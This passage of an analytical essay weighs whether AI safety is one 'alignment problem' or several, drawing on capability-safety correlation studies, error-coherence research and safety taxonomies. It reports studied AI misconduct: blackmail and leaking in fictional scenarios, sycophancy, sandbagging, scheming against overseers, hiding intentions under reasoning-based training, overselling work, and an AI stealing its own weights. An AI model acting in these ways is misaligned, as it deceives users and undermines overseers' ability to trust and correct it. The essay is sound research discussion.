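Dai and Christiano disagreed less about how many people should work on each problem. Dai suggested that a risk ten times smaller should have about a tenth as many people working on it. He counted roughly 20 full-time researchers on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values, so even by Christiano's estimate there should have been at least two. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one. So even a reader who accepts both Christiano's definition and his estimate of the risks should want some people to work on the problems outside that definition.

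Shah defended the claim about urgency for one of Dai's two problems. He thought it would be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it shouldn't do anything irreversible and high-impact in the meantime. He was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation, since an AI probably has to be very competent to do that and has to become so quickly, but he thought this problem was further away. He would also have supported using the split without implying anything about urgency, although he suspected it was too late for that.

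Dai replied that realising you should help is much easier than helping. He also pointed out that whether an action is "irreversible" depends on what you value, because reversing it means undoing the effects that matter. If the right values turn out to require stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonisation, spending resources on anything else could be an irreversible loss. An AI that is only slightly unsure about values can avoid whatever any of the likely candidates would count as a disaster. But if it has very little idea what is valuable, avoiding every possible disaster would rule out almost every action.

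In a related thread, Christiano answered that an AI can often recognise a momentous decision without knowing how to make it. An AI might need great sophistication to know whether a binding agreement with a rival AI is a good one, but it doesn't need much to see that an agreement restricting everything it will ever do is important, and to ask first. He accused another commenter of imagining an AI that is "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others". Dai asked why that was implausible, since a training method might work better in some areas than in others.

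I think the crux is the order in which an AI gains its abilities. Asking people before acting is a good safeguard against many disasters, but it doesn't help if the person who answers has already accepted a bad argument. A well-meaning AI that learns to persuade people before it learns to recognise bad philosophy could do a lot of damage, and making it more persuasive would increase the damage. By the sufficiency test, intent alignment solves Dai's problems only if "routine further work" produces the right kinds of competence early enough.

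Christiano later described a similar fear in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. He was scared of what might happen to humanity's long process of working out what it wants once AIs do much of the thinking. He compared this danger to misalignment because people don't get many tries at it. A society that has made a bad choice about what it wants may be happy with the result, so nobody would notice the mistake and start again. The "first critical try" argument therefore also applies to dangers that don't come from an AI's motives.

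### Measuring which problems shrink

If problems of competence mostly disappear as models improve, Christiano and Shah are right to worry about motives first. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the closely related question of whether generally more capable models also score better on safety tests. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

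They started with a table, B, with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 tests of capability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. After putting the columns on the same scale, they found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's score on it is its general capability:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

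This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every safety test so that a higher score was safer, so a negative correlation means the more capable models tended to be less safe.

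| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Coping with an older kind of adversarial text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
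| Behaving well in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave the problems those tests measure for bigger models to solve, and to work on problems that will persist as models grow.

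The pattern partly supports the split between motives and competence. More capable models know more about ethics, but they are also more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues tentatively describe this as a difference between tests of knowledge and tests of "propensities", or behavioural tendencies. They warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring, though. For example, resistance to adversarial text rose with capability on the older tests but not on the newer ones, although the verbal arguments for treating robustness as a separate problem were much the same for both.

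They also conclude that many distinctions between capability and alignment with human preferences make no difference, because scores on MT-Bench and a similar test correlate so closely with capability. That conclusion holds for task reliability, which is roughly what these tests measure. People prefer answers from a model that knows more, whatever the model is trying to do. But the correlation doesn't show that intent alignment improves with capability, and the sycophancy result suggests that some motives, or at least some tendencies, get worse as capability increases.

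The choice of measure can also decide whether a problem seems to shrink. A model is well calibrated if it's right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. When Ren and colleagues used the Brier score to measure this, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. When they used calibration error alone, it was 20.1%. For a model that is always c confident and right with probability p, the Brier score, where lower is better, is:

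(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second mostly reflects how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Another is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A company could report the better score as progress on honesty about uncertainty, when the model has only learned more facts.

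Sometimes a test has little to do with the problem it is meant to measure. Researchers on "scalable oversight" (supervising AIs whose work people can't fully check) often run experiments with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Models' scores on GPQA had a 77.7% correlation with their capability. More capable models therefore tend to score higher, but this isn't evidence that people are getting better at supervising them.

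### Tests on newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 56 tests, 39 of them about safety, and found the same general pattern. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other tests of the same thing. The relationship was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

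Their result for bias differs from that of Ren and colleagues, who found only weak correlations on their three main bias tests. This may be because different bias tests measure different things. In one question from BBQ, a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. They also found that scores on tests marked by another language model tended to correlate with each other whatever the tests were about, so some of these correlations may reflect the method of marking.

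Refusing harmful requests was an exception to the general pattern. Models that refused more of them also refused more harmless ones. A developer can improve either score by making the model more or less cautious, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The problems that don't shrink with capability look like several separate problems rather than a single one of "motivation". *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* to compare the tests that don't merely measure capability. The jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the others had very low correlations with one another, so a model that resists flattery may still be poorly calibrated.

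For AI agents, which act as well as answer, the most useful evidence comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and compared it with success at customer-service tasks, with resistance to jailbreaks, and with whether a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. These are their correlations, on a scale from −1 to +1:

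| Outcome | About 20 models from 2024–25 | About 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | +0.60 | not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

Knowledge correlated with task success, but not consistently with safety. The figures for the larger group look more hopeful, but they are too uncertain for us to tell whether the relationship really changed. Wang and colleagues had already found that a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests on seven models became +0.02 on 18 models. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

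Their jailbreak results, taken together with the negative ones from 2024, show that the relationship between capability and resistance isn't fixed. Capable models may have become harder to jailbreak, but the two studies used different models, attacks and scoring, so the comparison doesn't establish this.

Among models with similar knowledge scores, Wang and colleagues found large differences between companies, especially in resistance to jailbreaks. They don't claim that the companies' methods caused these differences, but we would expect them if safety depended on how much work a company put into it. The differences are also a reason to doubt that resistance to jailbreaks simply comes with capability.

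Weak models can appear safe because they are incompetent. One of the tests, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on it, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest. It is a small model with one of the lowest scores on the science questions. It may have refused more often, or it may just have tried the tasks and failed. If it tried and failed, it will stop being safe once someone makes it more capable.

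The evidence about hallucination is mixed too. The 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA suggests that better models repeat fewer popular misconceptions. But a model can reject a misconception and still invent a reference, and a newer model can hallucinate more than an older one, as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did. More competent assistants may not always be more honest about their work, either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppiness and overselling in Anthropic's models. It reports that some users find these problems less bad in OpenAI's Codex, although they also find Codex less competent at tasks that are vague or hard to check. This comparison is based only on users' impressions.

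### Wrong goals or a "hot mess"?

Another way to find out whether motives are the urgent part is to look at how capable models fail. If they fail in the same way every time, they may be pursuing a wrong goal. If they fail differently each time, they look more like a careless worker than a disloyal one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

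error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 when nearly all of the error is inconsistent.

The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, answered science questions, fixed software and responded to questions about AI risk. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

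Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes it more important to study training that rewards the wrong thing.

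This would weaken the case for putting motives first, but the measure can't bear that much weight. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test with probability p. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then:

error = 1 − p
variance = p(1 − p)
error-incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

On a single test, a model that passes nine times out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes one time in ten has 0.1. The better model scores as "more incoherent" because it rarely fails. This can't by itself explain why incoherence rises with longer reasoning, since models get fewer of those harder questions right. But it shows that a highly competent model can also have high incoherence.

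A post called *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar point with the example of a model that has a tiny bias and a somewhat larger variance. The model would be very incoherent by this definition, but it could still pursue goals contrary to ours. The post also argues that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Someone replying for the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

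Other critics accept the measurements but not the conclusion. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by the length of the models' reasoning, doesn't settle the matter. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence has at least three causes, which need different fixes.

The main difficulty for Christiano's view is that bias and variance don't correspond to motives and competence. An AI that wrongly believes its operator likes apples will buy apples every time, so its error is all bias even though it means well. An AI that blackmails someone in half of its runs has high variance, but nobody would call the blackmail a mere slip. (In the fictional scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.) *The Hot Mess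 of AI* gives some reason to expect long tasks to go wrong in unpredictable ways, but it doesn't show how many of those failures come from bad motives.

### Will better models solve a problem in time?

Even a perfect correlation with capability wouldn't show that a problem is about to disappear. A Spearman correlation compares models' rankings, not how safe any of them is. If three models block 1%, 2% and 3% of attacks, and the more capable ones block more, the correlation is 100% even though all three let through at least 97% of attacks. Ren and colleagues recognise this and also look at how steeply scores rise, but a steep rise among today's models may still level off before scores become acceptable.

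What matters is which of two levels of capability comes first. Call the capability at which a model becomes safe enough in some respect c(safe), and the capability at which a failure in that respect becomes catastrophic c(danger). Better models solve the problem in time only if:

c(safe) < c(danger)

The correlation is evidence that safety rises with capability, but it doesn't show where either point is. The results on weapons show that danger rises with capability too. A model that resists twice as many jailbreaks as a weaker one may still do more harm if the jailbreaks that succeed produce useful instructions the weaker model couldn't give. Yudkowsky also expects some failures to appear only once a model is capable enough to deceive its developers. If he is right, tests on weaker models won't reveal those failures.

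The correlations may also depend on people working on safety. More capable models often come from richer companies, which can also spend more on safety training. Ren and colleagues note that if developers widely adopted a good robustness technique, robustness might begin to rise with capability. That correlation would reflect the success of safety research, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the research had been unnecessary.

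### Which of the six problems are merely empirical?

Calling a problem "merely empirical" can mean that it needs no new concepts, or that companies will fix it anyway while improving their products. The evidence supports these claims to different degrees for the six problems Grietzer distinguishes.

Task reliability best fits both senses of "merely empirical". Researchers know what success looks like, customers pay for it, and scores rise as models become more capable. Even so, later models have sometimes hallucinated more than earlier ones, and companies differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. Testing and patching may be enough to fix these problems, but someone still has to do that work.

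Value learning is harder to classify, because it includes both knowing what people value and acting on it. The results on ETHICS show that models are learning a lot about ordinary morality as a by-product of learning everything else, but this knowledge doesn't ensure that they will act morally. It also doesn't settle what people would value after careful thought. Dai's questions about that are partly philosophical, so more experiments may not answer them.

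Protecting human agency may require few new concepts, at least where the threat is as easy to measure as flattery. But product improvement is unlikely to be enough, because sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, and a company has little reason to remove it if users enjoy it. Protecting people from skilled manipulation is more likely to require new concepts, because it is hard to define how manipulation differs from a good argument.

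The evidence on blackmail in fictional scenarios gives no reason to expect greater capability alone to help prevent an AI takeover. Companies want to sell agents that don't blackmail their customers, so they'll probably train out that behaviour where they can see it. Yudkowsky and the more optimistic researchers disagree about whether this also removes the motives behind the behaviour, and ranking current models can't resolve that disagreement.

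None of these studies measures intelligibility. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established tests. The lack of tests is a reason to doubt that the problem is merely empirical, since researchers who don't agree on what to measure may not yet have the concepts they need.

Long-term outcomes are the least likely to go well without deliberate effort. Improvements that make a model more useful also give it more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and no test of a single model can measure how a whole society will use it.

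## The view that there are several separate safety problems

Christiano split the problem into motives and competence, and ranked motives first. Other researchers divide AI safety into three or four problems and don't claim that solving one would solve the rest. Their lists suggest that it wouldn't, but the strength of this evidence depends on why they divided the field as they did.

### Four ways to divide the field

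*New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a post that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote for the AI company DeepMind. The post divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system the right purpose. Robustness means keeping it within safe limits when conditions change or somebody attacks it, and assurance means being able to understand and check it while it runs. All three are engineering tasks, and Ortega and Maini claimed only that the division was "a useful categorisation". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three parts. It did not cover how to connect AI systems to existing networks or how to train people to operate them, though it considered both worth attention.

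*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats alignment as one of four problems in machine learning (ML) safety and gives it no special rank. It divides the field by what people can do about hazards: build systems that withstand them (robustness), look out for them (monitoring), steer systems towards good objectives (alignment), and make the surroundings in which people use AI less hazardous (systemic safety). Systemic safety includes computer security and better decisions by political and military leaders.

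Both lists are now mainly of historical interest. They date from before ChatGPT, and neither gives misuse a heading of its own. More recent lists start from how the harm comes about. Rohin Shah, who had defended Christiano's split in 2018, later led a large group at Google DeepMind that sorted risks by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas:

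- Misuse: a user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

Suppose an AI that runs a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. That is a mistake, and ordinary testing could have prevented it. If the AI had known about the problem and hidden it, testing might not have been enough, because the AI could have behaved well during the tests. Shah and colleagues chose their four areas because they expect different remedies to work in each.

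Someone who thinks no single safety problem underlies the others can still give some problems priority. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect normal safety engineering and more capable AI to make mistakes less common, so on their view mistakes come close to being a "merely empirical" problem. They leave out structural risks because each may need its own new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone.

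The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which an international group of experts reviews the evidence for policymakers, groups risks under three headings. The legal blog Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes them as malicious use, where someone intends the harm; malfunctions, where the AI fails or operates outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Alignment is not one of the headings, and loss of control comes under malfunctions, along with everyday unreliability.

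The four lists would put the same three cases in different places:

| List | A car misreads a stop sign | Hackers use an AI to break in | An AI pursues goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega and Maini | Robustness | No clear place | Specification |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness | Monitoring and systemic safety | Alignment |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistakes | Misuse | Misalignment |
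| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Malfunctions |

### Is a list evidence of independence?

Separate headings show that somebody found it useful to discuss the problems separately, not that the problems have separate causes or solutions. A car's repair manual, for example, may have one chapter on the headlights and another on the radio, although a flat battery disables both. The lists also divide the problems in different ways, so they can't all be correct counts of the independent problems.

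Misuse and misalignment share some remedies in Google DeepMind's list, which is the best candidate for evidence of independence because it sorts problems by remedy. If the two needed completely different remedies, solving one would leave the other untouched. Shah and colleagues write that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". To prevent misuse, they would train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, restrict access to it and stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To prevent harm from misalignment, they would first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they would also treat the AI as a company treats an employee it doesn't trust, and again use monitoring and access control. In one of their examples, which belongs to both areas, a misaligned AI persuades a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

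The definitions of misuse, misalignment and mistakes overlap even in the simple case of the hackers. If the AI understands that it is helping with a forbidden break-in, the case is both misuse and misalignment, and if it doesn't, the case is both misuse and a mistake. Completely solving misalignment would therefore prevent only the misuse that the AI recognizes. It wouldn't help when hackers disguise their purpose, or steal the weights and retrain the model to obey them.

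Hendrycks and colleagues describe a dependence in the other direction, of alignment on robustness. They tell the story of a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. An AI can exploit its objective in a similar way. Suppose engineers train one neural network to score how well an outcome satisfies human values, and a second network to get the highest score it can. The second network can raise its score by exploiting the scorer's errors, just as an attacker looks for a doctored image that fools a classifier. The scorer has to resist this, so engineers who take this approach need some robustness before they can achieve alignment. This is a difficulty for the view that robustness will become routine once alignment is solved.

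They also apply something like the sufficiency test. Suppose engineers could give AI systems aligned objectives. Very unusual events might still make a system generalise badly and pursue the wrong goal. Attackers might still manipulate it or break into the computer it runs on, and people would still have to watch for unexpected abilities and malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety needs work on all four problems, like a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which one slice covers the holes in another. (The comparison works only if the holes don't line up.)

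This argument is much better evidence than the list, though it doesn't prove quite as much as they say. A system that ends up pursuing the wrong goal isn't aligned in Christiano's sense, whatever objective its engineers wrote down, so he would count that case as an unsolved part of alignment. Attackers do pose a separate problem, because an AI can be trying hard to do what its operator wants while somebody else takes over the computer it runs on.

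### Speaking of "the" alignment problem

If the problems only partly overlap, the phrase "the alignment problem" might mislead people. Grietzer thinks it does, because the idea that there is one such problem "precommits us to finding a reduction" of his six problems to one. People who accept the phrase may argue about which of the six is the real one and never consider that the six might need different treatments.

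He also thinks the phrase lets people rely on a theory without stating it. For example, many mainstream AI researchers call it alignment work when they make a model more reliable at its tasks, and researchers who worry about takeover often reply that this is just capability research under a better name. Each side assumes something about whether reliability helps prevent takeover, and Grietzer wants both to say what they assume and why. The Berkeley Model is his main example of a reduction, but he also sees an attempt to reduce all six problems to intelligibility. The research programmes involved don't yet claim to be complete solutions.

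Some commenters on the essay see less harm in the word "alignment". One would keep it and add a qualifier when needed, or use existing terms such as "interpretability" for making AI understandable and "the control problem" for avoiding takeover.

The commenter who compared "alignment" to "ethics", another broad but useful label, also gives a theory of how the problems relate. In this theory, intelligibility matters mostly because it helps prevent takeover. An AI that disobeys its users would probably ignore human values in general, but an obedient AI could still cause extinction if a bad person used it. The comment shows that someone can use the broad word and still be open about the theory behind it.

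"Ethics" isn't an exact parallel, however, because nobody expects to solve "the ethics problem". "The housing problem" is a closer comparison. People who use that phrase don't usually think that one reform would lower rents, shelter the homeless and repair damp flats, so saying "the" doesn't commit them to treating these as a single problem. Someone who says that AI can deal with the rest once we solve alignment does make that commitment. Grietzer is right to ask for the theory behind such a claim, though the claim is more at fault than the noun.

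Someone who replied to the comparison with ethics agreed that a name for the whole family of problems would be useful, but complained that people talk past one another. For example, the organisers of a workshop at a major machine-learning conference used "alignment" mostly for task reliability. A plural noun wouldn't fix this ambiguity, because two people who discuss "alignment problems" can misunderstand each other just as easily.

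The same discussion contains a better argument for separate problems than any point about grammar. A commenter asked how avoiding takeover differs from protecting human agency. The reply was that someone could aim for benevolent AI systems that keep people happy but leave them no autonomy. If that outcome counts as avoiding takeover, it solves one of Grietzer's problems and leaves another completely unsolved.

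### Three ideals that compete

Jha and colleagues make a stronger claim than Grietzer. They argue that the different meanings of "alignment" conflict, so that progress towards one can set back another. They begin with the fact that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what they want to align and with what.

They find three common standards for judging whether an AI is misaligned: task reliability, "social judiciousness" and takeover avoidance. An AI fails at social judiciousness if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. It fails at takeover avoidance if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A recommender system that gets clicks but polarises people succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness.

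| Ideal | What people want to align | What they want to align it with | Type of harm | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | None in particular | Positive |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | A moral or social standard from outside | From competence or incompetence | Negative |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future AGI optimises for | Any target that doesn't involve takeover | From competence | Negative |

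The "type of harm" depends on whether the AI is too good or too bad at something. An AI would have to be extremely competent to take over the world, so takeover is a harm from competence. A crime-prediction system that has learned shallow or biased patterns does harm because it is bad at its job. Social judiciousness covers both types, since an AI might also harm society by being very good at propaganda.

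Jha and colleagues use hallucination to show how these concerns can conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will want models to make fewer false statements. Someone worried about takeover may object unless developers also take specific countermeasures, because the same change could give a model a more accurate picture of its own situation. A model with bad goals could then scheme against its overseers more effectively or "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on a test).

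They can point to sycophancy as a similar example. To resist a user's pseudoscientific theory, a model needs good access to the facts and must sometimes contradict people. This may protect people from being drawn into a false view of the world. But those who worry that humans will gradually lose influence may dislike giving an AI company the power to overrule its users' beliefs.

The labels "positive" and "negative" refer to what people check. Positive alignment is about what an AI should do, and negative alignment about what it shouldn't. If D(a) means that the AI does act a, and W(a) means that we want it to, Jha and colleagues write:

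positive: for every act a, D(a) ⇒ W(a)
negative: for every act a, not W(a) ⇒ not D(a)

These two formulas are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other. The intended difference is practical. Developers can check whether a model completes a fixed list of tasks, but they can't list every way it might go wrong. For example, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were a step back for negative alignment because they hallucinated more than GPT-4.5, but a step forward for positive alignment if they were better at mathematics.

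The distinction is stronger than it appears in their formulas. They define positive alignment as the AI doing *only* what we want. "The AI does what we want" is more naturally written the other way round, as W(a) ⇒ D(a), which isn't equivalent to negative alignment even in logic. A brick has perfect negative alignment because it never does anything we don't want it to do, but it doesn't do anything we want either. Developers could therefore make a model safer in the negative sense just by making it less useful.

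Training on a model's written reasoning can also help task reliability but hurt takeover avoidance. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, users may be happier with it, but the model may learn to hide its intentions and keep behaving badly.

### Can one ideal contain aims that conflict?

Jha and colleagues reject the objection that a single broad concept of alignment covers all three ideals. They say this is impossible because, if a change helps one ideal and damages another, no single ideal can unify the two. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both be true of the same thing.

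Medicine shows why this doesn't follow. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, yet a healthy heart and healthy kidneys are both part of health. Suppose a change raises A and lowers B:

ΔA > 0 and ΔB < 0, so A ≠ B.

This proves that A and B are different, but they can still be parts of a larger good, such as U = A + B. If the change raises A by 3 and lowers B by 1, it raises U by 2.

The comparison with colours fails for a related reason. Nothing can be red all over and green all over, but a patient can have a healthy heart and healthy kidneys, even if one particular drug can't produce both. Likewise, an AI could hallucinate rarely and also have no wish to scheme. The examples show that some changes move an AI towards one ideal and away from another, but they don't rule out an AI that satisfies all of them.

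Even if fixing one safety problem can make another worse, that doesn't refute the claim that one master problem lies behind several of them. High blood pressure, for example, damages both the heart and the kidneys, whether or not a drug for one harms the other.

The same distinction between goals and methods appears in work on misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that making AGI pursue people's goals increases the danger that bad people will misuse it. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly have this effect, but argue that some approaches could in principle avoid it. If so, the trade-off comes from the techniques available and might disappear with better ones.

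The trade-offs still matter in practice. A doctor can know that the heart and the kidneys both matter to health without knowing how much kidney function to risk for the sake of the heart. Similarly, an AI company that counts both fewer hallucinations and less scheming as "alignment" still needs some other way to weigh one against the other. And because real solutions are partial, the company may make one problem worse for years while it works towards a system that would solve both.

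Jha and colleagues also argue that people who disagree about alignment disagree about facts, not only values. Nearly everybody wants to avoid an AI takeover, they say, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible. This is mostly right, though a researcher could also think a takeover is plausible but too distant to work on usefully, which is still a judgement about facts.

They give more weight to the objection that the ideals conflict in theory but seldom in practice. They agree that filtering a model's training data could help with both social harms and takeover without reducing its abilities much. Outside testing could also help with both. They reply that tests differ, so an auditor might check whether a model can copy itself when the real worry is racial bias. But that auditor has simply chosen the wrong test. A regulator could order both tests, and neither would make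 the other worse, so this isn't an example of competing ideals.

The last objection is that Jha and colleagues have no data. They answer that researchers have to understand the concepts before measuring anything, and that citation patterns can't show whether two ideals conflict. They suggest measuring how often a change that reduces hallucination also improves the abilities a model would need for scheming. That would be a good experiment, but until someone does it, their main example of a conflict remains a reasonable prediction.

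### Safety as a property of the whole system

Another way to deny that alignment is the master problem starts from the idea that social judiciousness depends on the setting. In their 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers can't make AI safe by working on the model alone, because the same output may be harmful in some contexts but not others. A model usually can't tell whether a persuasive email is for an advertising campaign or a fraud. An email provider can see the sender and the links, so it is better placed to stop the fraud.

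Safety engineers have long taken a similar view of other technologies. They study a product together with the people and organisations around it, identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely it is and look for ways to reduce the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. They blame the unsafe design on Boeing's efforts to keep up with competitors, which included taking shortcuts on safety and pressuring inspectors. Their other example is nuclear weapons, which are reliable technology but were especially dangerous during the Cold War because governments misunderstood each other.

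These cases show that a system can be dangerous even when its components are well made, and that a component may be badly made for reasons outside engineering. The structural risks that Shah and colleagues describe fit this pattern, since by definition nobody could have prevented them just by changing one system's alignment. Alignment may still help with these risks. If developers could train a model to follow any target, a regulator could require models to obey loosely worded rules, which are often the only rules available.

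The system view doesn't settle which part of the system matters most. Airlines, inspectors and pilots all affect the safety of a flight, but none of them can do much if a wing breaks off. Defenders of the master-problem view think a misaligned superintelligence would be like the broken wing. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context is convincing for email fraud, where other people can still step in, but much less convincing for an AI that could get around everyone who tried to stop it.

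Some researchers go further and treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, criticise this "Engineering Conception". They argue that the comparison adds nothing if it means only that both fields try to prevent harm, and that it excludes too much if it means AI safety must use the methods of engineering. It would then exclude arguments that an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, philosophical papers on human values, and proposals to license models according to how much computing power was used to train them. They also point out that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an autonomous AI agent. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect that safety methods for software won't carry over well to machine learning, just as methods for machinery didn't carry over well to software.

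This criticism works against the strong claim about methods, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about where safety comes from, since a philosopher or a lawyer can study the whole system as well as an engineer can.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the "Safety Conception", on which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject a "Catastrophic Conception" that covers only disasters from future systems, partly because minor and major harms can have the same cause. For example, language models produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both kinds of text were in their training data. On this view, a common aim is enough to make AI safety one field, so its problems don't all have to depend on a central one.

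Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the Safety Conception by comparing three imaginary research communities. In the first, people choose projects only by how much harm they expect them to prevent. In the second, people start by giving low priority to anything that isn't about future catastrophes, and in the third, to anything that isn't engineering. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, but this follows almost automatically from how they describe it. Real researchers can't be sure how much harm a project will prevent, so a rough rule might improve their choices even if it sometimes excludes good work. The argument is a good reason not to exclude social harms by definition, but it doesn't show how much money or attention each problem should get.

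### A problem with no end

In *alignment is infinite*, the researcher Kaarel Hänni denies that people could solve the largest safety problem, whereas the views above all assume that people could solve each one. Hänni's "big alignment problem" is to make things go well while people, or whatever comes after them, keep finding better ways to think, forever. New ways of thinking will keep bringing new dangers, and Hänni argues that no fixed set of rules could deal with all of them.

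His reason is that people usually can't understand a new way of thinking until it has arrived or is about to. Someone in 1900 could hardly have worked out how to manage the internet. Euclid's contemporaries used axioms, but it took two thousand years for Kurt Gödel and others to discover some of the most important facts about them. Hänni compares alignment to mathematics, where people find methods that work on many problems but nobody expects them to finish. If alignment could be finished, he thinks, it would be at about the same time as mathematics and technology, and by then people would have nothing left for a superintelligence to do.

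One possible objection is that a finite method can deal with infinitely many cases, just as a child who has learned long addition can add numbers that nobody has ever written down. Hänni replies that the right comparison is with a method for doing all of mathematics, which would have to keep developing as it was used. That is plausible, but it makes the disagreement smaller, because many people would be happy to call an AI that kept learning how to handle new dangers a solution, even though it would not be a fixed set of rules.

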